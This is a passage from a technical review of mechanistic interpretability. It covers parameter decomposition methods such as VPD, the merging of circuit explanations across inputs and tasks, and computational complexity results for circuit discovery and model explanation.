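The match holds by construction, regardless of how good the transcoders are. Suppose an MLP squares its input, but we describe it as doubling its input. For an input of 3, the MLP gives 9 and the description gives 6, so adding an error term of 3 makes the description exactly right. For an input of 5, the MLP gives 25, but the description with the same error term gives 13. Ladner and Althoff object that patching a stand-in for each input partly defeats the purpose of reproducing the model's mechanism.

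Freezing attention patterns has a similar drawback. In the indirect object circuit, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". A graph with fixed attention patterns could show "Mary" being copied to the output, but it would not explain the crucial step of why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

An accurate graph therefore shows its error terms as separate nodes, and researchers can calculate the share of influence on the output that passes through features. This share, called the replacement score, is 1 when no influence passes through error terms. Because the corrections give every transcoder its proper input, the score is a poor measure of how well the transcoders would work together without them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with 10 to 100 active features per token, one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the pruned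 neurons, but the neurons, after their linear correction, replaced the whole model better.

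## Combining explanations from different inputs and tasks

An attribution graph may cover every layer, but it explains only one input, so it is local in the second sense. To merge explanations of a thousand inputs into a general account of what the network does, researchers need some reason to believe that a part which matters on one input does the same job on the others, or at least does no harm there.

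### A lookup table that explains nothing

Bushnaq and colleagues, who split a network's weights into parameter components, give an example of how badly this can go wrong. For each input $x$ in the training data, they invent a component $\theta_x$, a set of weights that gives the network's output on $x$, and declare that only $x$ needs it. They then add one more component, equal to the network's weights minus the sum of all the $\theta_x$, and declare that no input needs it. The components now sum to the network's weights, and each input needs only one component, which reproduces the network's output on that input perfectly.

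Someone could invent these components without looking inside the network. They amount to a lookup table of the training data, so they don't explain how the network computes its outputs, and they don't cover new inputs.

Two such explanations can each be exact and still give wrong outputs when merged. Suppose a network computes $2p + 3q$, so its weights are $(2, 3)$, and the training data contains only the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, for which the correct outputs are 5 and 8. The invented component $(5, 0)$ gives 5 on the first input, and $(0, 4)$ gives 8 on the second. With a leftover component of $(-3, -1)$, the three sum to $(2, 3)$. Each explanation is exact on its own input, but adding the two invented components to cover both inputs gives $(5, 4)$, which outputs 9 and 13 instead of 5 and 8.

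### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), rules out such lookup tables by requiring that the components the network doesn't need for a given input have no effect on its output for that input.

It starts by writing each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

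Each subcomponent measures its input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes the result along another, $U_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training pushes it towards zero. Subcomponents from different matrices can be grouped into full parameter components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely did this because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

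A second network, trained at the same time, uses the activations to assign each subcomponent an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A penalty keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

The next step tests those importances. For each subcomponent, VPD picks a multiplier $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, then runs the network with the weights

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top} + m_\Delta\, \Delta.$$

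A subcomponent with importance 1 must be kept in full, while one with importance 0 can be kept, removed or shrunk to any size in between, as can $\Delta$. Training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances until the output stays close to the original for any choice of these multipliers. There are too many combinations to try all of them, so VPD draws some multipliers at random and finds others with an adversarial search, which changes them step by step to damage the output as much as possible.

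Removing unneeded subcomponents in any combination is a much harder test than removing them all at once. The network in the earlier example makes two copies of a number and subtracts one from the other. Removing both copies leaves the output at zero, so the easier test would count both as unneeded. VPD counts both as needed because removing only one changes the output.

Another penalty discourages subcomponents that serve two unrelated mechanisms. The weights of two mechanisms sometimes add up to a matrix simple enough to be one subcomponent, and keeping the number of important subcomponents low does not separate them. VPD therefore gives a larger penalty to one subcomponent that is important half the time than to a pair that are each important a quarter of the time.

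VPD had two predecessors, both from 2025. In attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), every component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed too much compute for anything but toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced the simple subcomponents and tested them by removing them at random. Random removals proved too weak a test for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversarial search, a search afterwards could find combinations of removals that made the output worse than random guessing.

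### Merging the explanations of two inputs

Let $S_1$ be the set of components that the input $x_1$ needs and $S_2$ the set that $x_2$ needs. On $x_1$, every component outside $S_1$ can stay or go. The output is therefore about the same whether we keep only $S_1$ or also keep the members of $S_2$, and the same reasoning applies to $x_2$. Writing $f(x \mid \theta)$ for the output on $x$ with weights $\theta$, we have

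$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_2} \theta_i\Big) \approx f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} \theta_i\Big).$$

The lookup table fails this condition. On the input $(1, 1)$, the component $(0, 4)$ should be unneeded, but keeping it raises the output from 5 to 9. The components $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ satisfy the condition. Only $(2, 0)$ is needed on the input $(1, 0)$, and only $(0, 3)$ is needed on $(0, 1)$. Their sum gives the right output on both inputs. It also gives the right output on $(1, 1)$, which neither explanation covered, although the formula doesn't guarantee this.

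One can then add a third input and a fourth. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to work up from single inputs to narrow tasks such as closing brackets, then to increasingly broad accounts of the model. The same condition seems to prevent feature splitting. When they varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000.

The formula describes only outputs. Researchers can use it to merge two sets of weights, but they still have to work out what the merged set does.

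### How well a real decomposition meets the condition

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to their language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed 24 weight matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that were in use, of which an average token needs 205, or about 2%. With all the subcomponents kept and only $\Delta$ removed, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It rose to 2.84 when they shrank the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts and to 2.94 when they removed them completely, so the unneeded subcomponents do contribute something together.

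The adversarial search did much more damage. The table gives the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that ignored the text and gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, if the figures use natural logarithms. So after 160 steps, the search has made the model far worse than uniform guessing by altering only parts that are supposed not to matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, fairly describes the any-combination requirement as only partially satisfied.

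It is hard to know how much this matters for merging. The formula needs the output to hold up only under the combinations of removals that come from merging, in which the extra subcomponents are the ones that other inputs need, and not under the worst combination. The combinations from merging are neither random nor chosen to do harm, so the damage could be anywhere between the mild result and the severe one. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for merging. One improvement they propose is to direct the search towards sums of the subcomponents that other inputs need, which would come much closer to testing the formula itself.

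### Why perfect robustness may be too much to ask

A network that keeps many circuits in superposition could fail the strictest test even if researchers have divided it correctly. Each idle circuit adds a little interference to the calculation. Suppose that 10,000 idle circuits each add either 0.001 or −0.001, at random. These mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.1, which is harmless if the signal is 1. But an adversarial search can remove every circuit that subtracts 0.001, which raises the total to about 5, five times the signal.

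For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues use the same multipliers in the search for every text in a batch, which had 128 texts in the test above. Interference varies from text to text, so a combination that does harm throughout the batch is more likely to reveal a real flaw. Since the figures in the table come from this restricted search, interference on single texts is unlikely to explain all the damage. Bushnaq and colleagues also suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

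They suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should survive the removals someone might actually want to make. For example, an engineer might remove the subcomponents that matter for biology and expect everything else to keep working. This standard seems right for editing a model, but it is less helpful for ruling out rare behaviour because it tolerates failures on a few unusual inputs.

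The choice of test also affects how many subcomponents an explanation needs. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Fourteen subcomponents are enough for this prediction when all the others are removed at once, but they fail completely when an adversarial search chooses which of the others to keep. The model also predicts ">" earlier in the same text, right after "u". For that prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues used the adversarial search to decide which subcomponents the explanation had to include, and the result contained 162.

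### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Those explanations are attribution graphs, in which each arrow shows how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on the given input. A computational graph would also give the function each step applies, so you could calculate the output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that you can't do this with their graphs and that their explanations are therefore incomplete.

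Suppose one node multiplies its two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and another computes $a + b - 1$. When both inputs are 1, each node outputs 1, and a small change in either input changes both nodes by the same amount. A graph based on the effects of such small changes (gradients) therefore has identical arrows for the two nodes. But when both inputs are 2, the first node outputs 4 and the second outputs 3. Graphs for more inputs would show that the nodes differ, but someone would still have to work out the two functions.

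Gradients can also misrepresent how much a part matters. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes upstream hardly affect it. The arrows into that head are then weak, even if removing an upstream part would redirect its attention.

Bushnaq and colleagues have started to study the functions themselves by looking at how subcomponents combine inside MLP neurons. Their early results suggest that the combinations are simpler than they could have been, but the researchers consider the evidence far from conclusive.

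### Direct tests of merging

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, adapted VPD to decompose only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. Running the method on those inputs alone doesn't work, for the same reason that the invented component $(5, 0)$ doesn't. A few prompts produce activations in only a few directions, so nothing constrains what the subcomponents do in the other directions. When they tried it on two prompts, the subcomponents reproduced the right outputs, but removing any one of them badly disrupted the model on other text. They solved this by also training on ordinary text and by giving each matrix a catch-all component for everything the model doesn't use on the chosen inputs.

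They then tested whether the subcomponents for two prompts together are those for the first prompt plus those for the second. The prompts were "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always continue with "np" and "pd". Decomposing the 67-million-parameter model for both prompts at once gave 77 subcomponents. Of these, 69 closely matched subcomponents from separate decompositions for each prompt, with 18 found only for numpy, 19 only for pandas and 32 for both. The other eight had no close match.

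This is a good result, although the prompts are very similar. In the full decomposition of the model, the same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents. The numbers differ partly because the targeted method can combine two subcomponents into one if they are always active together, in the same proportion, on the chosen inputs. How finely the method divides the network therefore depends on the inputs, so two teams studying different inputs may get parts of different sizes. The 1,708 subcomponents are 17% of all those in use, for only six tokens of text, so merging even a few inputs can produce a large set.

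In a twelve-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to "np" and one specific to "pd", and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model then continued "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. This result is better evidence that the subcomponents are real mechanisms than their ability to reproduce the original output, because training had not optimised them for such a swap.

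They also tried a much broader target, CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6, but its predictions were much worse on every other language they tested, where the divergence was at least 2.

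A merged explanation can still leave out a mechanism that duplicates another. If either of two mechanisms is enough on its own, the method can mark one as needed and the other as unneeded. Removing the unneeded parts in every combination doesn't expose the mistake, because the part marked as needed stays in place. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number in two attention layers, either of which sufficed, and their method missed many of the duplicates. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. Such a method could also miss the backup name mover heads in GPT-2 small.

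VPD seems to have trouble finding any readable parts in larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compared it with their own method on single weight matrices from three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Their method ties each subcomponent to a feature of the activations and trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the whole model's. To measure readability, they gave a language model four examples on which a subcomponent was active, plus one intruder, and asked it to find the intruder. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their subcomponents and 20% of the time with VPD's, which is no better than chance.

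Cao and colleagues left out the training objective that tests removals in combination because it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their parts are easier to read, but their training does not ensure that explanations of two inputs can be merged.

### Uniting circuits for different tasks

Many researchers explain whole tasks instead of single inputs, as with the indirect object circuit. If they could combine circuits for simple tasks into circuits for harder ones, they would not have to study every task from scratch.

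In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) made an early attempt to combine circuits, using a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained to edit strings of symbols. They found a circuit for each of ten operations by learning which neuron outputs the model needs and replacing the rest with their averages. They then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron output that belonged to either one.

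Some unions could perform tasks that neither circuit could perform alone. The "repeat" circuit outputs a string twice and the "reverse" circuit outputs it backwards. Neither can perform "echo", which outputs the string and then its last symbol again, but their union performed it with 78% accuracy. The union of "reverse" and "swap" (which exchanges the first and last symbols) reached 33% accuracy on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end.

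It is unclear what these gains mean. No sequence of repeating and reversing turns a string into its echo, so the union can't be applying one operation after the other. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the parts of one circuit may shift the activations of the other towards a task that the full model can already do. The full model has over 95% accuracy on "echo", and any union restores more of the full model, so some of the improvement may come from having more parts. Comparing the union with "repeat" plus an equal number of random neurons would help separate these explanations.

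The unions also lost abilities. The "reverse" circuit was 96% accurate on its own task, but only 45% accurate after Mondorf and colleagues united it with "swap". The "repeat" circuit's accuracy on plain copying fell from 90% to 80% when they added "reverse". If these circuits met the condition that VPD trains for, adding parts that a task doesn't need would make little difference. But part of the loss may instead have occurred because each union took the average values for its missing neurons from only one of the two circuits.

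*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combined a circuit for addition and subtraction with one for multiplication and division, and compared the union with a circuit for two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45". The union and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring connections and 470 of their top 1,000. As a control, the paper compared the addition and subtraction circuit with the multiplication and division circuit (51 and 357 shared) and with a circuit for number sequences (42 and 286). This control only compares single circuits, so it doesn't rule out that a union of two unrelated circuits might also share many connections with the two-step circuit.

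They also used the union to fine-tune a model on the two-step task. They trained small additions to every layer, with larger ones in five layers. The model was 65.5% accurate when the union determined the five layers, 67.2% when the real two-step circuit did, and 62.3% when they were chosen at random. Standard fine-tuning reached 64.7% at best, with more than twice as many trainable parameters. The union evidently helps locate the relevant layers. But the researchers didn't run the union by itself on a two-step problem, so we don't know whether it can solve one.

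### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

The overlap between circuits for different tasks raises a more basic doubt about whether each task has a circuit of its own. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit is consistent, with most of the same parts recurring from one example to the next, and whether it is specific, so that removing it damages that task more than other tasks. They used five language models and six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions.

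They used two fast methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to score the importance of each part of the model, once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the parts and once with single MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of parts as the example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits. In the table, reuse is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task loses, on average, when they remove its own circuit than when they remove another task's.

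| Parts | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLPs are consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Removing one usually hurts performance more than removing a random set of the same size and kind, but it hurts almost every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Removing even the parts that belonged to only one of two circuits usually damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where removing such parts eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

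Neuron circuits are specific, in that removing one mostly damages its own task, but they are inconsistent, in that hardly any of their neurons recur across examples. If you merge a thousand single-example explanations by keeping only what most of them share, you lose about 96% of a typical explanation. Keeping everything that appears in any of them would give an enormous circuit. Using SAE features instead of neurons doesn't solve this. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

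These results also weaken the common inference from shared components to a shared algorithm. An earlier study found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect object circuit also belonged to a circuit for answering questions about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that two tasks can have parts in common simply because every task needs them. The amount of overlap also depends heavily on the scoring method. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

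### Merging 39 speech circuits

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) combines the most circuits so far. It extracts one circuit from HuBERT, a speech model, for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects only whether its sound occurs in a recording. The aim was to merge the circuits and use them to transcribe whole syllables.

Plain unions worked badly even for pairs of vowels, for two reasons. The first is that some circuits use 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser circuit dominates. Wei and colleagues correct for this by scaling each circuit according to its density. For example, if two circuits use 2% and 18% of a matrix, the target is their geometric mean, 6%, so they multiply the first by 3 and the second by ⅓. The second reason is interference, where a weight that one circuit relies on disrupts another. To limit this, they go through the network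 one matrix at a time and use the union only if every circuit still does its own task almost as well as before. Otherwise, each circuit keeps its own version of that matrix.

The order of merging matters as well. The table gives the accuracy at choosing the right vowel out of 15.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| Add one vowel at a time | 77.9% |
| Merge in pairs, then pairs of pairs | 81.8% |
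| Merge the most compatible groups first | 82.2% |
| Full HuBERT model | 86.4% |

On whole syllables, the merged circuits were 64.8% accurate, compared with 66.0% for the separate ones. At least some of the sounds shared a merged version in 99.5% of the matrices, but all of them shared the same version in only 30.3%. Merging therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if researchers check each step and undo the harmful ones, but the formula for merging two inputs would require circuits to fit together without any checking.

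The step from single sounds to syllables also happens outside the merged circuits. Another circuit determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first, and the program then puts the two predicted sounds in that order. Wei and colleagues supplied this rule themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether HuBERT combines sounds in a similar way.

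## The computing cost of working out the whole from its parts

Correct descriptions of every part of a network are of limited use if deriving a fact about the whole from them takes too long. For example, 100 yes-or-no inputs can be set in about $10^{30}$ ways, so nobody can check a claim about all of them by running the network on each one. Sometimes there is a much faster method. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, can often show when such a method probably doesn't exist.

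### Questions with fast and slow answers

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about them. Barceló, Monet and colleagues imagine a journal that uses a model to accept or reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get a rejected paper accepted, which of the paper's features were enough to guarantee rejection, or what share of papers with those features the model accepts. They define one type of model as more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question is in a lower complexity class.

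The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For example, P includes the problem of checking whether a path connects two points in a graph. Researchers usually treat P as the class of feasible problems.

NP contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly 75. You can check a proposed set of numbers by adding them, but finding the right set may take a long search. Researchers call the hardest problems in NP "NP-complete". A polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and the hardness results below rest on this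 or similar assumptions.

coNP, the counterpart of NP, is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has a short proof. "Does this network reject every input?" is in coNP, because a single accepted input proves the answer is no. Many safety claims have this form, since they state that something never happens.

The task in a counting problem is to find how many solutions exist. These problems form the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), and the hardest of them, the #P-complete problems, are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. For example, you can find an input that a linear model accepts by switching on every feature with a positive weight and switching off the rest, but counting all the accepted inputs is #P-complete.

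For a linear model, finding the smallest change that alters the output is in P, because you can rank the features by how strongly each supports the current output and flip them in that order. For a neural network, the same problem is NP-complete because neurons can act as logic gates. A ReLU neuron that adds up $n$ yes-or-no inputs and subtracts $n-1$ outputs 1 only if every input is 1, so it computes AND. Neurons like this can be wired into any logical formula, and questions about the network are then as hard as questions about the formula.

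Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. It measures how much work a computer must do, not how well a person understands the model, and the ranking of two types of model can change depending on which question is asked about them.

### A vote among simple models

An ensemble is a model that combines the outputs of several smaller models, often by majority vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked how much harder an ensemble is to explain than one of its members. They considered five questions about a model's output on a single input. The last is what a feature's Shapley value is, meaning its average contribution to the output over all possible orders of adding the features.

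| Question | One decision tree | Vote of trees | One linear model | Vote of linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the output, whatever the others are? | P | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | above NP | P | above NP |
| What is the smallest change that alters it? | P | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
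| If these features stay fixed, how often does the output stay the same? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | P | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"Above NP" means the class $\Sigma_2^p$, whose hardest problems would probably remain hard even with a device that solved any NP problem instantly. The second question belongs to this class because answering it requires searching for a set of features and checking each candidate set against all the values of the other features.

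The questions stay hard for a vote among many models even when each model has a fixed small size. This gap in difficulty between one model and several doesn't arise for neural networks, because a vote among networks is itself a network.

A small ensemble that decides by majority vote illustrates the difficulty. It has five members, two of which always vote no. The other three each compare a different pair of the yes-or-no inputs A, B and C, and vote yes if the two inputs differ. The ensemble outputs yes only if all three of these members vote yes. Any two of them can vote yes together, but all three never can, as in the story of the three boxes, so the ensemble always outputs no.

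Even with thousands of such rules, it is easy to find out whether all of them can vote yes at once. You set A to yes, and each rule that mentions A then forces the value of another input, which forces others, until you reach a contradiction or have a consistent set of values. If some inputs have no link to A, you repeat this for them. But if there are 100 rules and 59 members that always vote no, a majority needs only 80 of the rules. The value of A no longer forces the value of B, because the rule that compares them might be one of the 20 that can vote no. You have to choose which rules to give up, and each choice affects the others. This is equivalent to the maximum cut problem, which is NP-complete. Each rule is as simple as before, so the difficulty comes entirely from requiring a majority instead of a unanimous vote.

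For linear models, two members can be enough to make a question hard. Suppose five features have weights 14, 23, 31, 37 and 52. One model outputs yes if the weights of the features present total at least 80, and another outputs yes if the total is at most 80. Both output yes only when the total is exactly 80. No combination of features gives 80, but confirming this may require checking all 32 combinations. Bassan and colleagues use this problem, known as subset sum, to prove that the first and third questions are hard for two linear models. Their proof for the second question uses five models, and the last two questions are already hard for one. When the weights are small whole numbers, as they are here, a table of the possible totals gives the answer quickly, so this kind of hardness depends on weights with many digits.

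An ensemble of a few decision trees is easier to explain. A tree sorts every input into one of its leaves, and each leaf has a fixed output. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves, and a combination can occur unless two trees require different values of the same feature. Three trees with ten leaves each have 1,000 combinations, which a computer can check one by one, while 100 trees with four leaves each have about $10^{60}$. A few deep trees are therefore easier to explain than many shallow ones. For any fixed number of trees, four of the five questions can be answered in polynomial time. The exception is finding the smallest set of features, which is hard even for one tree. Linear models can't be enumerated this way, because a linear model's total can be different for every input.

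A sum is sometimes much easier to analyze than a vote. In an additive model, each feature passes through its own function and the model adds the results. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, showed that if each feature takes values from a fixed short list, the smallest set of features that settles the output can be found in polynomial time, even if every function is a neural network. This is possible because one can try all the values of each feature separately and record the worst case. If the features vary continuously, the problem becomes hard again for neural networks, because finding the worst case of even one function is hard.

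### Searching for circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked similar questions about the neurons inside a network. They studied MLPs, which have no attention heads, and defined a circuit as a subset of the neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output on its own as the whole network does.

Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete, even for a single input. The proof encodes a question about acquaintances as a network, such as whether a group includes four people who all know one another. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each person, a neuron for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. The input switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both people are on, and the output switches on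 only if at least six pair neurons are on. If the group has at least six such pairs, the full network outputs yes. A circuit of 12 neurons that also outputs yes must consist of the input, the output, and the neurons for four people and six pairs, so it exists exactly when four people all know one another.

To find a group of four people, a computer can try every foursome, but the work grows steeply as the size of the group increases. As in the transistor argument, every neuron in this network has a one-sentence description and every connection is known, yet no known method finds the small circuit quickly in all such networks.

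The table gives the main results. "Given inputs" means one input or a finite list of them.

| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most this size? | NP-complete | above NP |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Does ablating some small set of neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Does patching some small set of neurons produce another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
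| Does some small set overlap every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any few neurons from this set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons are active on these inputs but not on those? | P | not settled |

Adolfi and colleagues show that limiting the number of layers, the number of outputs, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit is generally not enough to make the hard questions manageable. The acquaintance network already has only four layers, one input, one output and connection weights of 1. Limiting the total number of neurons does help, but only because one can then try every subset.

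Testing whether a network still works after losing neurons is easier when the set of candidate neurons is small. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a computer can test the removal of each one.

Adolfi and colleagues also found a less demanding task that is always easy for given inputs, which is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal. If neurons are removed one after another in some order, the network works at the start and fails once all of them are gone, so at some point removing one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point among a million neurons in about 20 tests. But the circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

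Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how much weaker this is with a toy network of two inputs and six parts. The output combines all six parts by XOR, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0.$$

The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. The first five parts form a quasi-minimal circuit, because removing $v_1$ breaks it. Removing any single part breaks the circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not. No part or group can be removed from $\{v_2, v_4\}$ without breaking it, yet the smallest circuit is $v_1$ alone. These last two circuits also explain the output differently: $\{v_1\}$ copies $x_2$, while $\{v_2, v_4\}$ combines both inputs and cancels $x_1$.

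### When all inputs are easier than one

Finding a circuit that is sufficient for all inputs is harder than finding one for a single input. Running a circuit once is enough to check it on one input, but a circuit meant to work on all inputs could fail on any of them.

For some questions about input features, an explanation that covers all inputs can be easier to compute than an explanation of a single output, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) found in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. Suppose a model outputs yes when at least 11 of 21 features are present, and all 21 are present in the current input. Any 11 of them guarantee the output, so it has 352,716 smallest explanations. But only the full set of 21 determines the output on every possible input. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one minimal set of features that works for all inputs, consisting of every feature that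 can change the output by itself on at least one input. The set can therefore be found by testing features one by one instead of searching through combinations of them.

For decision trees, finding the smallest set of features is NP-complete for one input but in P for all inputs. For neural networks, the task goes from above NP to coNP-complete, which is easier but still hard. For linear models, the task is harder for all inputs than for one. On one input, the features' contributions are known and can be ranked. For all inputs, one has to determine whether a feature could ever tip the total over the threshold, which is another form of subset sum.

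The explanation for all inputs is easier to find partly because there is no choice about what to include, but it can be long and uninformative, like the list of all 21 features. It is also unique only if every combination of feature values can occur. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives the example of two sensors that always agree. Either one can be left out, so there are two minimal sets. This exception matters for language models because most combinations of words never occur in real text.

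Simas also measured how much the range of inputs can matter. A handwritten-digit classifier read 16 blocks per image, each with one of four values. Eleven of the blocks were enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out images, but 15 were necessary over all 4.3 billion possible combinations. The full check was feasible only because the classifier was a decision tree, so Simas could compare its leaves instead of listing the inputs. For a general logical circuit, checking that even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete.

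### Worst cases, trained networks and approximate answers

These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works on every network, but not one that works on most of the networks people care about. SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true, often succeed on large practical problems even though the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues point out that one could translate the NP-complete questions about circuits into such formulas and use the same solvers.

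They also argue that methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another or return unfaithful circuits, as we would expect if the problem were hard in practice. This is weak evidence, because a crude method can also fail on an easy problem.

Trained networks may also be easier cases, since they are not trained to encode puzzles about acquaintances. Redundancy could help, because a search is more likely to find a circuit for a behaviour if many circuits produce it. But Adolfi and colleagues note that redundancy also means more rival explanations, which is the problem Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks. *MechRL* (2026) gives better evidence that trained networks have useful regularities. It describes an agent that learned to find circuits by removing connections from a model. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find faithful circuits for behaviours it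 had not encountered, without a new search for each. That would be surprising if every behaviour posed an unrelated puzzle. However, a faithful circuit need not be the smallest one, and most of the theorems are about the smallest.

Researchers may not need the smallest circuit, but for several of the questions, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee an answer within a fixed number of neurons of the best one, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion. A method can still be useful without such a guarantee. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, which estimates the connections between a language model's neurons in polynomial time. These hardness theorems also mostly concern circuits that reproduce a yes-or-no output exactly, whereas Wang and colleagues accepted a circuit that only approximates a logit difference.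 Adolfi and colleagues leave open how much easier the search becomes if the output only has to be close.

Approximation works well for common behaviour but poorly for the rare failures that safety researchers often want to rule out. Suppose we want to know how often a network accepts its input. Testing 10,000 random inputs estimates the share to within about one percentage point for any network. But if the network accepts only one input in a trillion, the test will almost certainly find none, and we can't distinguish the network from one that never accepts anything. Barceló and colleagues prove that a fast method for linear models can estimate the number of accepted inputs to within any chosen percentage of the true number, however small that number is. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for neural networks.

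### Circuits with proofs

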